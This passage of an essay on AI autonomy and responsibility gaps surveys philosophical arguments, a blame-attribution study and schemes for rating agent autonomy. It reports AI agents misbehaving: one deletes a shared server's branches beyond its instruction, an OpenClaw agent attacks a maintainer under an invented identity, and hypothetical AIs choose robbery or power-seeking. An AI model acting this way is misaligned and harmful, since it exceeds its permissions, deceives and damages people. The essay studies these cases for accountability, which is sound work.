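Such a system easily meets Russell and Norvig's condition, since most of what it can do comes from training and very little from rules its designers wrote. Whether it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions depends on the level of abstraction, as with the matchboxes. Suppose an agent saves notes about its user and handles the same request differently a week later. The user sees a system whose behavior has changed. An engineer sees a model whose parameters are unchanged and a longer file of notes, like a matchbox with more beads in it.

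Whether an LLM agent is autonomous, in the sense of changing state without a stimulus, depends on where one draws the line between the agent and its environment. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task, and different models settled into different characteristic patterns of behavior. This supports the claim that the agents can act without instructions. But a program kept the models running, and if that program is part of the environment rather than the agent, every step was a response to a stimulus.

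The demanding senses of autonomy are harder to apply. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), citing Frankfurt among others, argues that AI agents lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency because they are not known to have beliefs and desires in the traditional sense. As with Johnson's argument, the premise is a better reason to be uncertain about their agency than to deny it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives more specific evidence. Its agents could send email and manage files, but they lacked the model of themselves needed to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. An agent with so little self-knowledge would have difficulty doing what Dworkin requires, although people also misjudge their own competence and better agents may do so less. *Agents of Chaos* makes no claim about moral agency and uses the word "responsibility"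 only for people and institutions.

A functionalist can answer that a model's written reasoning sometimes plays the role Frankfurt gave to higher-order desires. If a model writes that it should not let flattery sway its assessment, and then judges more harshly than it otherwise would have, something has governed one tendency in the light of another. The best way to test this would be to remove or alter the reasoning and check whether the conduct changes. If the conduct stayed the same, the reasoning was only commentary. If it changed, the model would have passed a behavioural version of Frankfurt's test, but the hypnotist objection would remain, because the model's developers may have trained the resistance to flattery too.

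Minimal agency seems to be the standard that current machines are furthest from meeting. A language model stays intact when it fails at its task, and a company pays for its electricity either way. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time would come closer, though it would still depend on people to make its chips.

### Who would have to answer

Suppose a hospital uses a program that learns to adjust drug doses, and the program gives a patient a fatal dose. A rule on "autonomous systems" could use "autonomous" in any of these senses.

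| Sense of autonomy or agency in the rule | Whether the rule covers the program | Who or what could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's self-legislation | Almost certainly not | People, under some other rule |
| Frankfurt's or Dworkin's reflection | Only if a court finds that it reflects on its own goals | The program in principle, if the finding is right |
| Russell and Norvig's learning | Yes | Those who trained, tested and deployed it |
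| Barandiaran and colleagues' minimal agency | No | People, under some other rule |
| Floridi and Sanders's three conditions | Yes, if the court looks only at its behaviour | The program as the thing to correct, and people for any explanation |

Kant's and Frankfurt's senses of autonomy are poor tests for deciding which machines a rule should cover. Like Britain's old requirement that a weapon understand its commander's intent, they would exclude nearly every dangerous machine, and no inspection could settle the borderline cases. They are better suited to deciding whether a machine itself could ever deserve blame. A program that truly governed itself could deserve it, and its makers' relation to it might then be roughly that of parents to an adult child. The program would also have a claim to a fair hearing before anyone deleted it.

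Russell and Norvig's definition covers systems whose behaviour their designers did not explicitly program, and it is sensible to require more testing and better records for such systems. But the definition would exclude a dosing program that followed a fixed but badly written formula, so it should not be the only criterion for deciding which systems the rule covers.

Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, the hospital could apply the most severe sanction available by deleting the program. The patient's family would still have no explanation of why the program had learned to give that dose, or why nobody had set a maximum. Only the people who built, bought and supervised the program could be made to explain this.

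## Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

A regulator can make the people behind the dosing program explain it, but perhaps none of them deserves blame. They may have tested it carefully, and it may have learned something afterwards that no reasonable test would have revealed. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone seemingly ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody fittingly is.

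### Machines that learn after their makers sell them

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for a machine. A manual, whether written or implicit, describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. When a candle burns down a house, whoever lit it is responsible if it burned normally, and the manufacturer is responsible if it exploded.

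No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules while in use. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. Some machines learn while in use, and for some of the outcomes neither their makers nor their users had that knowledge and control.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
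4. So nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

Matthias spends most of the paper on the second premise and never argues for the third. In one example, a lift in an office tower learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have removed every such error beforehand, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

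Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, so his conclusion looks broader than it is. The manufacturer can be liable for the lift's mistakes even when it is not at fault, so the harder problem is blame, and criminal punishment where it depends on blame.

### Sparrow's three suspects

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI makes no targeting error and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame when the machine does it.

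The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as officers do when they order long-range artillery to fire. Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible if the weapon is merely unreliable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine what it does, and Sparrow thinks that blaming the officer becomes unfair at some point.

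The machine is the last candidate for responsibility. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that would move us. If we punished such a being and then found it innocent, we would owe it recompense. No weapon in existence or in development is close to being able to suffer in this way.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, since the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. Accidents sometimes make this impossible, but a weapon that typically makes it impossible is unethical to use. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, although Sparrow expects the speed of combat to force humans out of the decision. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify hostile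 aircraft, much as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado.

### Three meanings in one argument

"Autonomous" can mean that nobody supervises a machine, that nobody can predict what it will do, or that it governs itself. The argument that autonomy leaves nobody responsible works only if, under the same meaning, the makers and users cannot control the outcome and the machine is not to blame for it.

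| Meaning | Do makers and users lack control and foresight? | Is the machine beyond blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | Not for that reason: nobody supervises an alarm clock | Yes |
| Unpredictable | Of the exact outcome, yes; of the kind of outcome, often not | Yes |
| Self-governing | Plausibly | Probably not |

An argument for a responsibility gap can fail by using "autonomous" in two senses. For example, someone might argue that a Harpy is autonomous because it finds its target radar without help, that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does, and that the Harpy's crew is therefore not responsible. The first premise is true only if "autonomous" means unsupervised, and the second is plausible only if it means self-governing.

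Matthias comes close to this with a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. The machine is unsupervised, but its designers set it to err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. They could not know which healthy patients it would frighten, but they knew it would frighten some and decided that this was acceptable. If that decision was wrong, they are to blame.

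Sparrow distinguishes the meanings more carefully, and says that weapons that merely work without immediate human control raise no new ethical problem. The difficulty comes from Sparrow's principle, drawn from the self-governing sense, that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This principle is doubtful even for people. Someone who hires a killer shares the blame for the murder, although the killer chose to commit it. And if a weapon did govern itself in the full sense, it would be responsible and there would be no gap.

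Sparrow answers that some agents fall in between, as child soldiers already do. A child with a rifle makes real choices that the commander does not control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible when such children kill civilians. This seems wrong. Recruiting children under fifteen is a war crime, and most people would heavily blame an adult who armed a ten-year-old and sent the child into a village, whatever the child then chose to do.

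A better version of the argument avoids the word "autonomous" altogether:

1. Blame for a harm fits a person only if they intended it or unreasonably ignored a risk of that kind of harm.
2. Machines that learn will sometimes cause harm that nobody intended, where everyone involved took reasonable care.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame, because it does not govern itself.
4. So nobody will deserve blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.

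This argument is valid, and its premises are plausible. But how often such cases now occur depends on how often people take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable changes with experience. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then injures a small child. The manufacturer might have had an excuse in 2004, but a company that let a robot experiment with its gait around children today would have no excuse for failing to expect a collision.

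The conclusion that nobody is responsible is also weaker than it first appears. Nobody deserves blame when lightning causes harm, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap. The bombing in Sparrow's example feels different because a human who did the same thing would be a criminal, and replies to Sparrow differ on whether that resemblance matters.

### Supervisors and known risks

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, denies that present machines act independently enough to leave nobody responsible. Suppose an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible, having started the robbery, watched over it and been ready to step in if necessary. Nyholm compares self-driving cars and military robots to the child, because people set their goals, supervise them and update or withdraw them. To decide which people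 are most responsible, Nyholm would ask who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works.

These are good questions for an investigator, but the account relies on a loose idea of supervision. In one of Nyholm's cases, commanders count as supervising a robot because they will stop using it if it fails to serve their goals. That lets them decide whether to use it again, but gives them no control over a strike that has already killed someone. A nominal supervisor may also have lost track of what the machine was doing, and blaming that person could create the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it.

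The comparison with a partner isn't really necessary. A drone may not share a plan with anyone in the way a child can, but people are also responsible for how they use dangerous tools. Nyholm gives the example of someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Nobody can predict what the device will do, but its user is plainly responsible for the harm it causes.

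The most damaging reply to Matthias is that statistical knowledge of a risk can be enough to make someone responsible. Matthias dismisses such knowledge, writing that knowing 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But a drunk driver also has only statistical knowledge, not knowing who will be on the road or whether anyone will be, and is still blameworthy because the risk was unreasonable.

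But accepting a known risk is not always blameworthy. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks surrendering soldiers once in every 500 strikes. An officer who sends it against a garrison that is about to surrender deserves blame if it kills surrendering soldiers, even though the officer could not have known which strike would go wrong. An officer who uses it against a column that is still fighting, because artillery would kill more people in nearby villages, may deserve none. Blame here depends on the available alternatives and precautions, and little on autonomy in any of the three senses.

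### Whether a gap would matter

Some harms will occur even when everyone has been careful. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument is discussed in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), compare these harms to bridge collapses. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution. It can accept the same of robots if they reduce the overall risk, minimise the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it means for AI. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to write standards for AI, and the comparison with bridges would hold once those standards existed.

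Königs likewise accepts in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that autonomous systems may create gaps, but challenges pessimists to explain why anyone should worry about them. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that this position is incoherent, since a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about wording, because Königs could pose the same challenge about harms for which nobody is to blame.

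Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, or blame is appropriate and falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is whether machines meet a morally acceptable level of risk. Their view is probably the best answer to the improved argument. If everyone took reasonable care, the bombing of the surrendering soldiers was a terrible accident and not a crime, even though it looked like one. Veluwenkamp later argued, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

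In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard also denies that technology creates a gap, but for a different reason: moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can include new technological entities. People can learn to criticise, correct and restrict machines, but as with Floridi's sanctions, it is hard to see what this adds to repairing them. A grieving family may reasonably want more than a repair.

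Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides have looked at only one kind of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom blame fits | A crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software made its diagnosis |
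| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to a public forum | A welfare agency that relies on a contractor's secret software |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | A manager who thinks the product's effects on users are someone else's concern |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about the first gap. The other three can arise even when a machine does not learn and is not autonomous in any sense. A welfare agency can avoid explaining a decision if it was made with a fixed formula that the agency's contractor refuses to disclose. The Geneva negotiators' principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines does not solve this problem, because the agency may accept responsibility and still be unable to explain its decision.

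These gaps are also easier to close than the first. A legislature can forbid an agency from buying software it cannot explain, or require a manufacturer to name the person who must act on test results. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on such legal or technical fixes alone. They prefer to design machines, organisations and training together to preserve meaningful human control. This includes the tracing condition, which Santoni de Sio helped to develop.

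### Command responsibility

Nyholm compares the officer who deploys a robot to a commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, by which international criminal law punishes superiors for their subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective command and control of the forces and knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the proper authorities, and the crimes must have resulted from the failure to control the forces properly.

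Suppose an officer hears that a platoon has been shooting prisoners and does nothing, and the platoon shoots more. The officer gave no order and may have disapproved, but is guilty because of having had the power and the duty to stop the shootings.

Command responsibility fits machines poorly because it depends on a subordinate's crime. A crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, so a drone that cannot intend anything commits no crime for which the officer could be held responsible. The duty to refer offenders to the authorities also serves no purpose when the offender is a drone, although the officer can still ground it and report the failure. It is also unclear what the officer "should have known", because an error rate of one in 500 does not warn of a particular crime the way a report that a platoon shoots prisoners does.

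None of this protects an officer who deliberately uses a drone to kill civilians, because that officer commits the crime directly. Nor does it protect the superior of an operator who does so, since the operator is an ordinary subordinate. A careless officer is the difficult case. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that robots could not distinguish a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because doing so requires understanding human intentions. An officer who knows a weapon has this limitation and sends it into a crowded town deserves blame. But the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge for direct guilt, and its "should have known" standard applies only where a subordinate has committed a crime. The officer could still face trial, because some tribunals have accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians and national military law may punish negligence.

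The gap here is in criminal law, and lawmakers could close it by making it an offence to deploy a weapon recklessly. They would not have to claim that the weapon committed a crime or that the officer controlled everything it did.

A state can be held responsible even when no individual officer is found guilty. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates the protocol's rules to pay compensation if the case demands it. But victims can rarely sue a foreign state over its conduct in war, because its immunity usually blocks the case in national courts. It may also be unclear whether a strike that nobody intended broke the law, since many of the rules concern what attackers knew and what precautions they took.

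In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" as an answer. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and a war tort would be a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. Crootof compared the problem to one from the Industrial Revolution, when accidents with new machinery helped produce modern tort law. Such a system could make states pay even without fault, which would give them a financial reason to test their weapons well, though a rich state might treat compensation as a cost of war. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for each death. States would also have to agree to it, including those with the most autonomous weapons, which would have the most to lose.

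### Whom people actually blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how ordinary people assign cause and blame in five studies with 689 participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI system both play a part in hacking hundreds of bank accounts, then rated everyone involved from 0 to 100.

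In the first study, with 50 participants, a user asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to rob a bank. Participants' blame ratings averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. The second study compared three levels of autonomy, with 52 to 56 people in each group (the group sizes total 162, three more than the reported number of participants). At the low level, the user tells the AI to break into the bank. At the medium level, the user sets only the goal of making money. At the high level, the user only mentions political plans, and the AI decides to seek power and steals the money to get it.

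The effect sizes below give the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally large.

| Rating | Low | Medium | High | Effect, low to medium | Effect, medium to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User as cause | 82 | 51 | 48 | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| AI as cause | 62 | 80 | 78 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Blame for user | 87 | 50 | 49 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Blame for AI | 47 | 74 | 73 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

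Blame shifted sharply from the user to the AI when the AI chose the method, but barely shifted further when the AI also chose the goal. A small difference between the medium and high levels of autonomy could go undetected in groups of this size, but a large one probably would not.

Autonomy may not explain the whole shift. At the low level, a user described as "malicious" orders a crime, whereas at the medium level the user makes a careless but innocent request. Participants may therefore have blamed him less because he had done less wrong. A better test would keep the user's intention the same and vary only how much the AI decides.

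The third study, with 160 people, reversed the roles. When an AI told a man to rob the bank and he did it, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose the robbery himself, they rated his blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. People seem to hold humans to a higher standard, or at least find it easier to blame them.

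The fourth study added a developer. In the medium version, the developer had not done adequate safety tests and the user went shopping while the AI worked. The developer's blame score was about 82 and the AI's was 68. The user's score fell to 36, from 50 in the second study, even though he had now failed to supervise the AI.

Carro and Lagnado argue that these results count against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans causally responsible when an AI chooses the means. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that such blame would be unfair, which no survey can refute. They did not predict that people would stop blaming anyone. The high scores for the AI even lend some support to the philosopher John Danaher's worry, which Nyholm discusses, that people will want to punish someone for harm by robots and find no suitable target.

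The studies are more useful for predicting what juries and voters will do. Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so the results suggest that a user's lawyer should emphasise how much the AI decided for itself. Even for this purpose the studies are limited, because participants read a few paragraphs in which the facts were certain and did not hear evidence or deliberate as a jury would.

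The fifth study gives a good reason not to treat such judgments as a guide to fairness. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the robbery and a tool that carried it out. At the medium level, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system. The two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment, and the second was about eight years older on average, so the description may not explain all of the difference. But the user made the same request in both stories, so describing the software in more detail did not make him less blameworthy.

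## What autonomy means for AI agents

In the last of Carro and Lagnado's studies, people saw the tool that carried out the robbery as more of a cause than the language model that planned it. The tool was the "agentic" part of the system, but there is little agreement on what makes a real AI system agentic. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* warns that "agentic AI" now covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows, so an organisation may buy a system whose abilities and risks it did not plan for. Researchers have proposed several definitions that are more precise, but these measure different things, and some only partly measure autonomy.

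### What the definitions measure

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other software. They listed four characteristics that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without being told how
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening
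- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future

A search engine has little agency in this sense, because the user types each query, picks the papers and writes the review. A program that needs only the topic and returns a finished literature review has much more. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they say corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, so they are autonomous without having agency. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) traces the new risks of agents to the same four characteristics.

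*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, divides "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution. Independent execution is the closest of these to autonomy, and the paper defines it as how far a system can *reliably* achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. An agent that runs unattended all night and does the job badly would therefore score low on independent execution but high on directness of impact.

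*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of AI agents, alongside efficacy (how much the agent can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it from A.0 to A.5 on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. At A.2 the principal, the person or people the agent works for, must stay engaged and be ready to take control. At A.3 the agent does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

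Separating the dimensions is useful because systems with the same level of autonomy can differ in what they affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign autonomy level A.3 to both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it has tools such as a browser. AlphaGo can affect nothing except the game, so a rule based only on autonomy would burden it needlessly. However, their measure of efficacy has a gap. It covers simulated environments, environments that the agent can influence only through human intermediaries, and physical environments. An agent that deletes files on a company's server fits none of these well, because the files are real, there is no human intermediary, and the agent touches no tangible object.

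*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* ranks agents by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, picks a tool and its inputs, or decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

All of these are matters of degree, so a law that used one would need a cut-off. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) first proposes minimum requirements for a system to count as an agent, then places the systems that meet them on a spectrum with several dimensions. Legislators would find that order more convenient, although they would still have to decide where on the spectrum each duty begins.

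### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They name each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
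| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves problems the agent cannot, and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log, and can only switch the agent off |

Their central claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from what it is able to do. In their example, an agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user searches the web while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on demand. At level 4, the agent plans the study and chooses the data, interrupting the user only for things like a login or confirmation of the report's format. At level 5, the user submits the request and receives a report.

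The claim is convincing for capable agents, because a developer can always make one stop and ask a person. It also explains how a very limited program can be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs calculations all day with nobody watching.

The definition of a user is the weak point for accountability because it includes other AI systems. If one agent hands a task to another and approves its actions, the second agent is at level 4 even though no human has seen those actions. A regulator who wanted a person to be accountable for the result would have to add that the approver must be human.

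#### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, could issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

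The proposed test gives the agent a set of tasks and a user on standby. In the first round the user offers no help, and an agent that reaches the required success rate is rated level 5. If it falls short, the user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

This procedure partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. Suppose a developer builds an agent that never asks anyone anything and fails half its tasks. Its design is level 5, but it would fail the first round and could not get a level 5 rating. This is a safety problem because certifiers should most want to catch an incompetent agent that never asks for help. A better test would record what the agent does when nobody answers it, especially whether it waits or goes ahead, and measure its success rate separately.

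### One coding agent, two permission settings

A programmer tells a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent deletes branches on the company's shared server as well as on the programmer's own computer, and a colleague loses a week's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions a similar incident, in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server.

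Under the first setting, the agent shows each command and waits for approval, and the programmer approves the deletion. Under the second, the programmer has given the agent standing permission to run commands and learns of the deletion afterwards. The model is the same in both cases. Most of the schemes do not explicitly assign responsibility, so the last column lists the person each one suggests is responsible.

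| Scheme | Asks before each command | Has standing permission | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Low directness of impact | High directness of impact | Humans in both cases, but no particular one |
| Shavit and colleagues | Low independent execution | Higher, if the agent is reliable | Whoever departed from good practice |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | About A.2 | A.3 or A.4 | The principal, as far as oversight was possible |
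| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, arguably lower | Between levels 4 and 5 | The user for approvals, the developer for the level |
| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* | Top level | Top level | Whoever decided to build it |

The last scheme gives the model the same rating in both settings, because its criterion is whether the model writes and runs code, which it does in both. Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, the change of setting alters the rating on one of four characteristics.

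Feng and colleagues' scheme should fit the example best, since it is based on the user's role, but neither setting fits neatly into one level. When the agent asks before every command, the user acts as an approver, which is the role at level 4. Yet Feng and colleagues also say that an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, and at level 1 an agent likewise waits for approval before carrying out its suggestions. When the agent has standing permission, the programmer looks like an observer, which is the role at level 5. But at that level the user can only switch the agent off, whereas this programmer can interrupt it and type a new instruction.

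Shavit and colleagues give the most practical account of who should be accountable when an AI agent causes harm. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company that developed the model could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have denied it access to money, and the airline could have required human consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. They also want agreed good practices for each party, so that an investigator can tell who failed to follow them.

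In the branch example, the developer could have trained the agent to ask which branches counted as old. The deployer could have blocked deletions on shared servers unless somebody confirmed them. Under the first setting, the programmer also had a chance to read the command and has to explain why it looked acceptable. Under the second, the programmer has to explain why they granted permission. That decision is easier to defend if the product's documentation suggested the agent would not touch shared work.

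All of this assumes that someone can find the user. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. An agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after a change it had proposed was rejected. It used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the only visible actor could not be held accountable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement persists, but they accept that changing the arrangement can. An obvious change to try would be requiring agents to carry a traceable link to their operators, one of the measures Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention.

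### What people actually let agents do

A developer can set an agent's default level of autonomy, but users change settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from Claude Code, its coding agent, and others from the API that other companies' software uses to access the models.

Claude Code typically worked unattended for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise did not jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Duration is a crude measure of autonomy, because a faster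 model finishes the same work sooner without being less independent.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it acts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and a lack of interruptions does not show whether a user is watching.

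For other companies' software, Anthropic could examine only single actions. About 73 per cent of them appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is best treated as an upper limit. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The data cover only one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the actions were software engineering.

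Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, produced jointly by the model, the user and the product. This usefully corrects the idea that the developer alone chooses it. A certifier who tested Claude Code with its default settings would have missed how experienced users ran it in more than 40 per cent of their sessions. Because a certificate states a maximum level of autonomy, it would have to cover the product's most permissive setting.

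Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about ten actions per instruction overall, with about five for people whom the classifier rated as novices at the task and twelve for experts. Long stretches of independent work therefore do not necessarily mean that the person in charge lacks expertise.

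Deleting the shared branches was a decision about how to do the work, the kind that Claude usually makes. Ordinary use of a coding agent therefore resembles the medium level of autonomy in Carro and Lagnado's studies, where the AI chose the means and participants blamed it more than they blamed the user.

The study left out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Those sessions matter most for questions about supervision, and without them the figures probably overstate how involved people are across all uses.

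### Whether a user who approves everything is an approver

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a programmer who clicks "approve" on everything is still an approver, because the design assigns that role. In practice the programmer has become a poorly informed observer, since each click dismisses the only information the system provides.

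A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer will approve 93 per cent of an agent's commands if 93 per cent are sensible. Control depends on whether the user would refuse a bad command. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks harmful and recording how often users catch it, much as airports test their baggage screeners. A user who misses nearly all of these requests is not exercising control, even if the log records their approval of every command.

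Shavit and colleagues suggest minimum review times as one way to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". They add that users need enough context to understand what they are approving. Waiting would not have helped the programmer if the screen showed only a cryptic command with no sign that the branches were shared. The programmer could have refused but, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, would have had no reason to.

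Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require approval for every action, which would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. An approval requirement would slow down the product Anthropic sells, but the argument fits both the approval figures and the older research on supervisors. Monitoring works best for software, where people can test the result and often undo a mistake, and badly for a large bank transfer, where noticing the error a minute later may be too late. A sensible rule would rely on monitoring for most actions and require approval for a short list of serious or irreversible ones, including deletions on shared servers, so that people see few enough requests to read them.

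The log would also be more useful for deciding who should answer for a deletion. If the programmer approved one deletion that day, and was told plainly in the request that colleagues were using the branches, it is fair to ask the programmer to justify it. If the deletion was the two-hundredth request that afternoon, the company that designed the approval screen has more to explain.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

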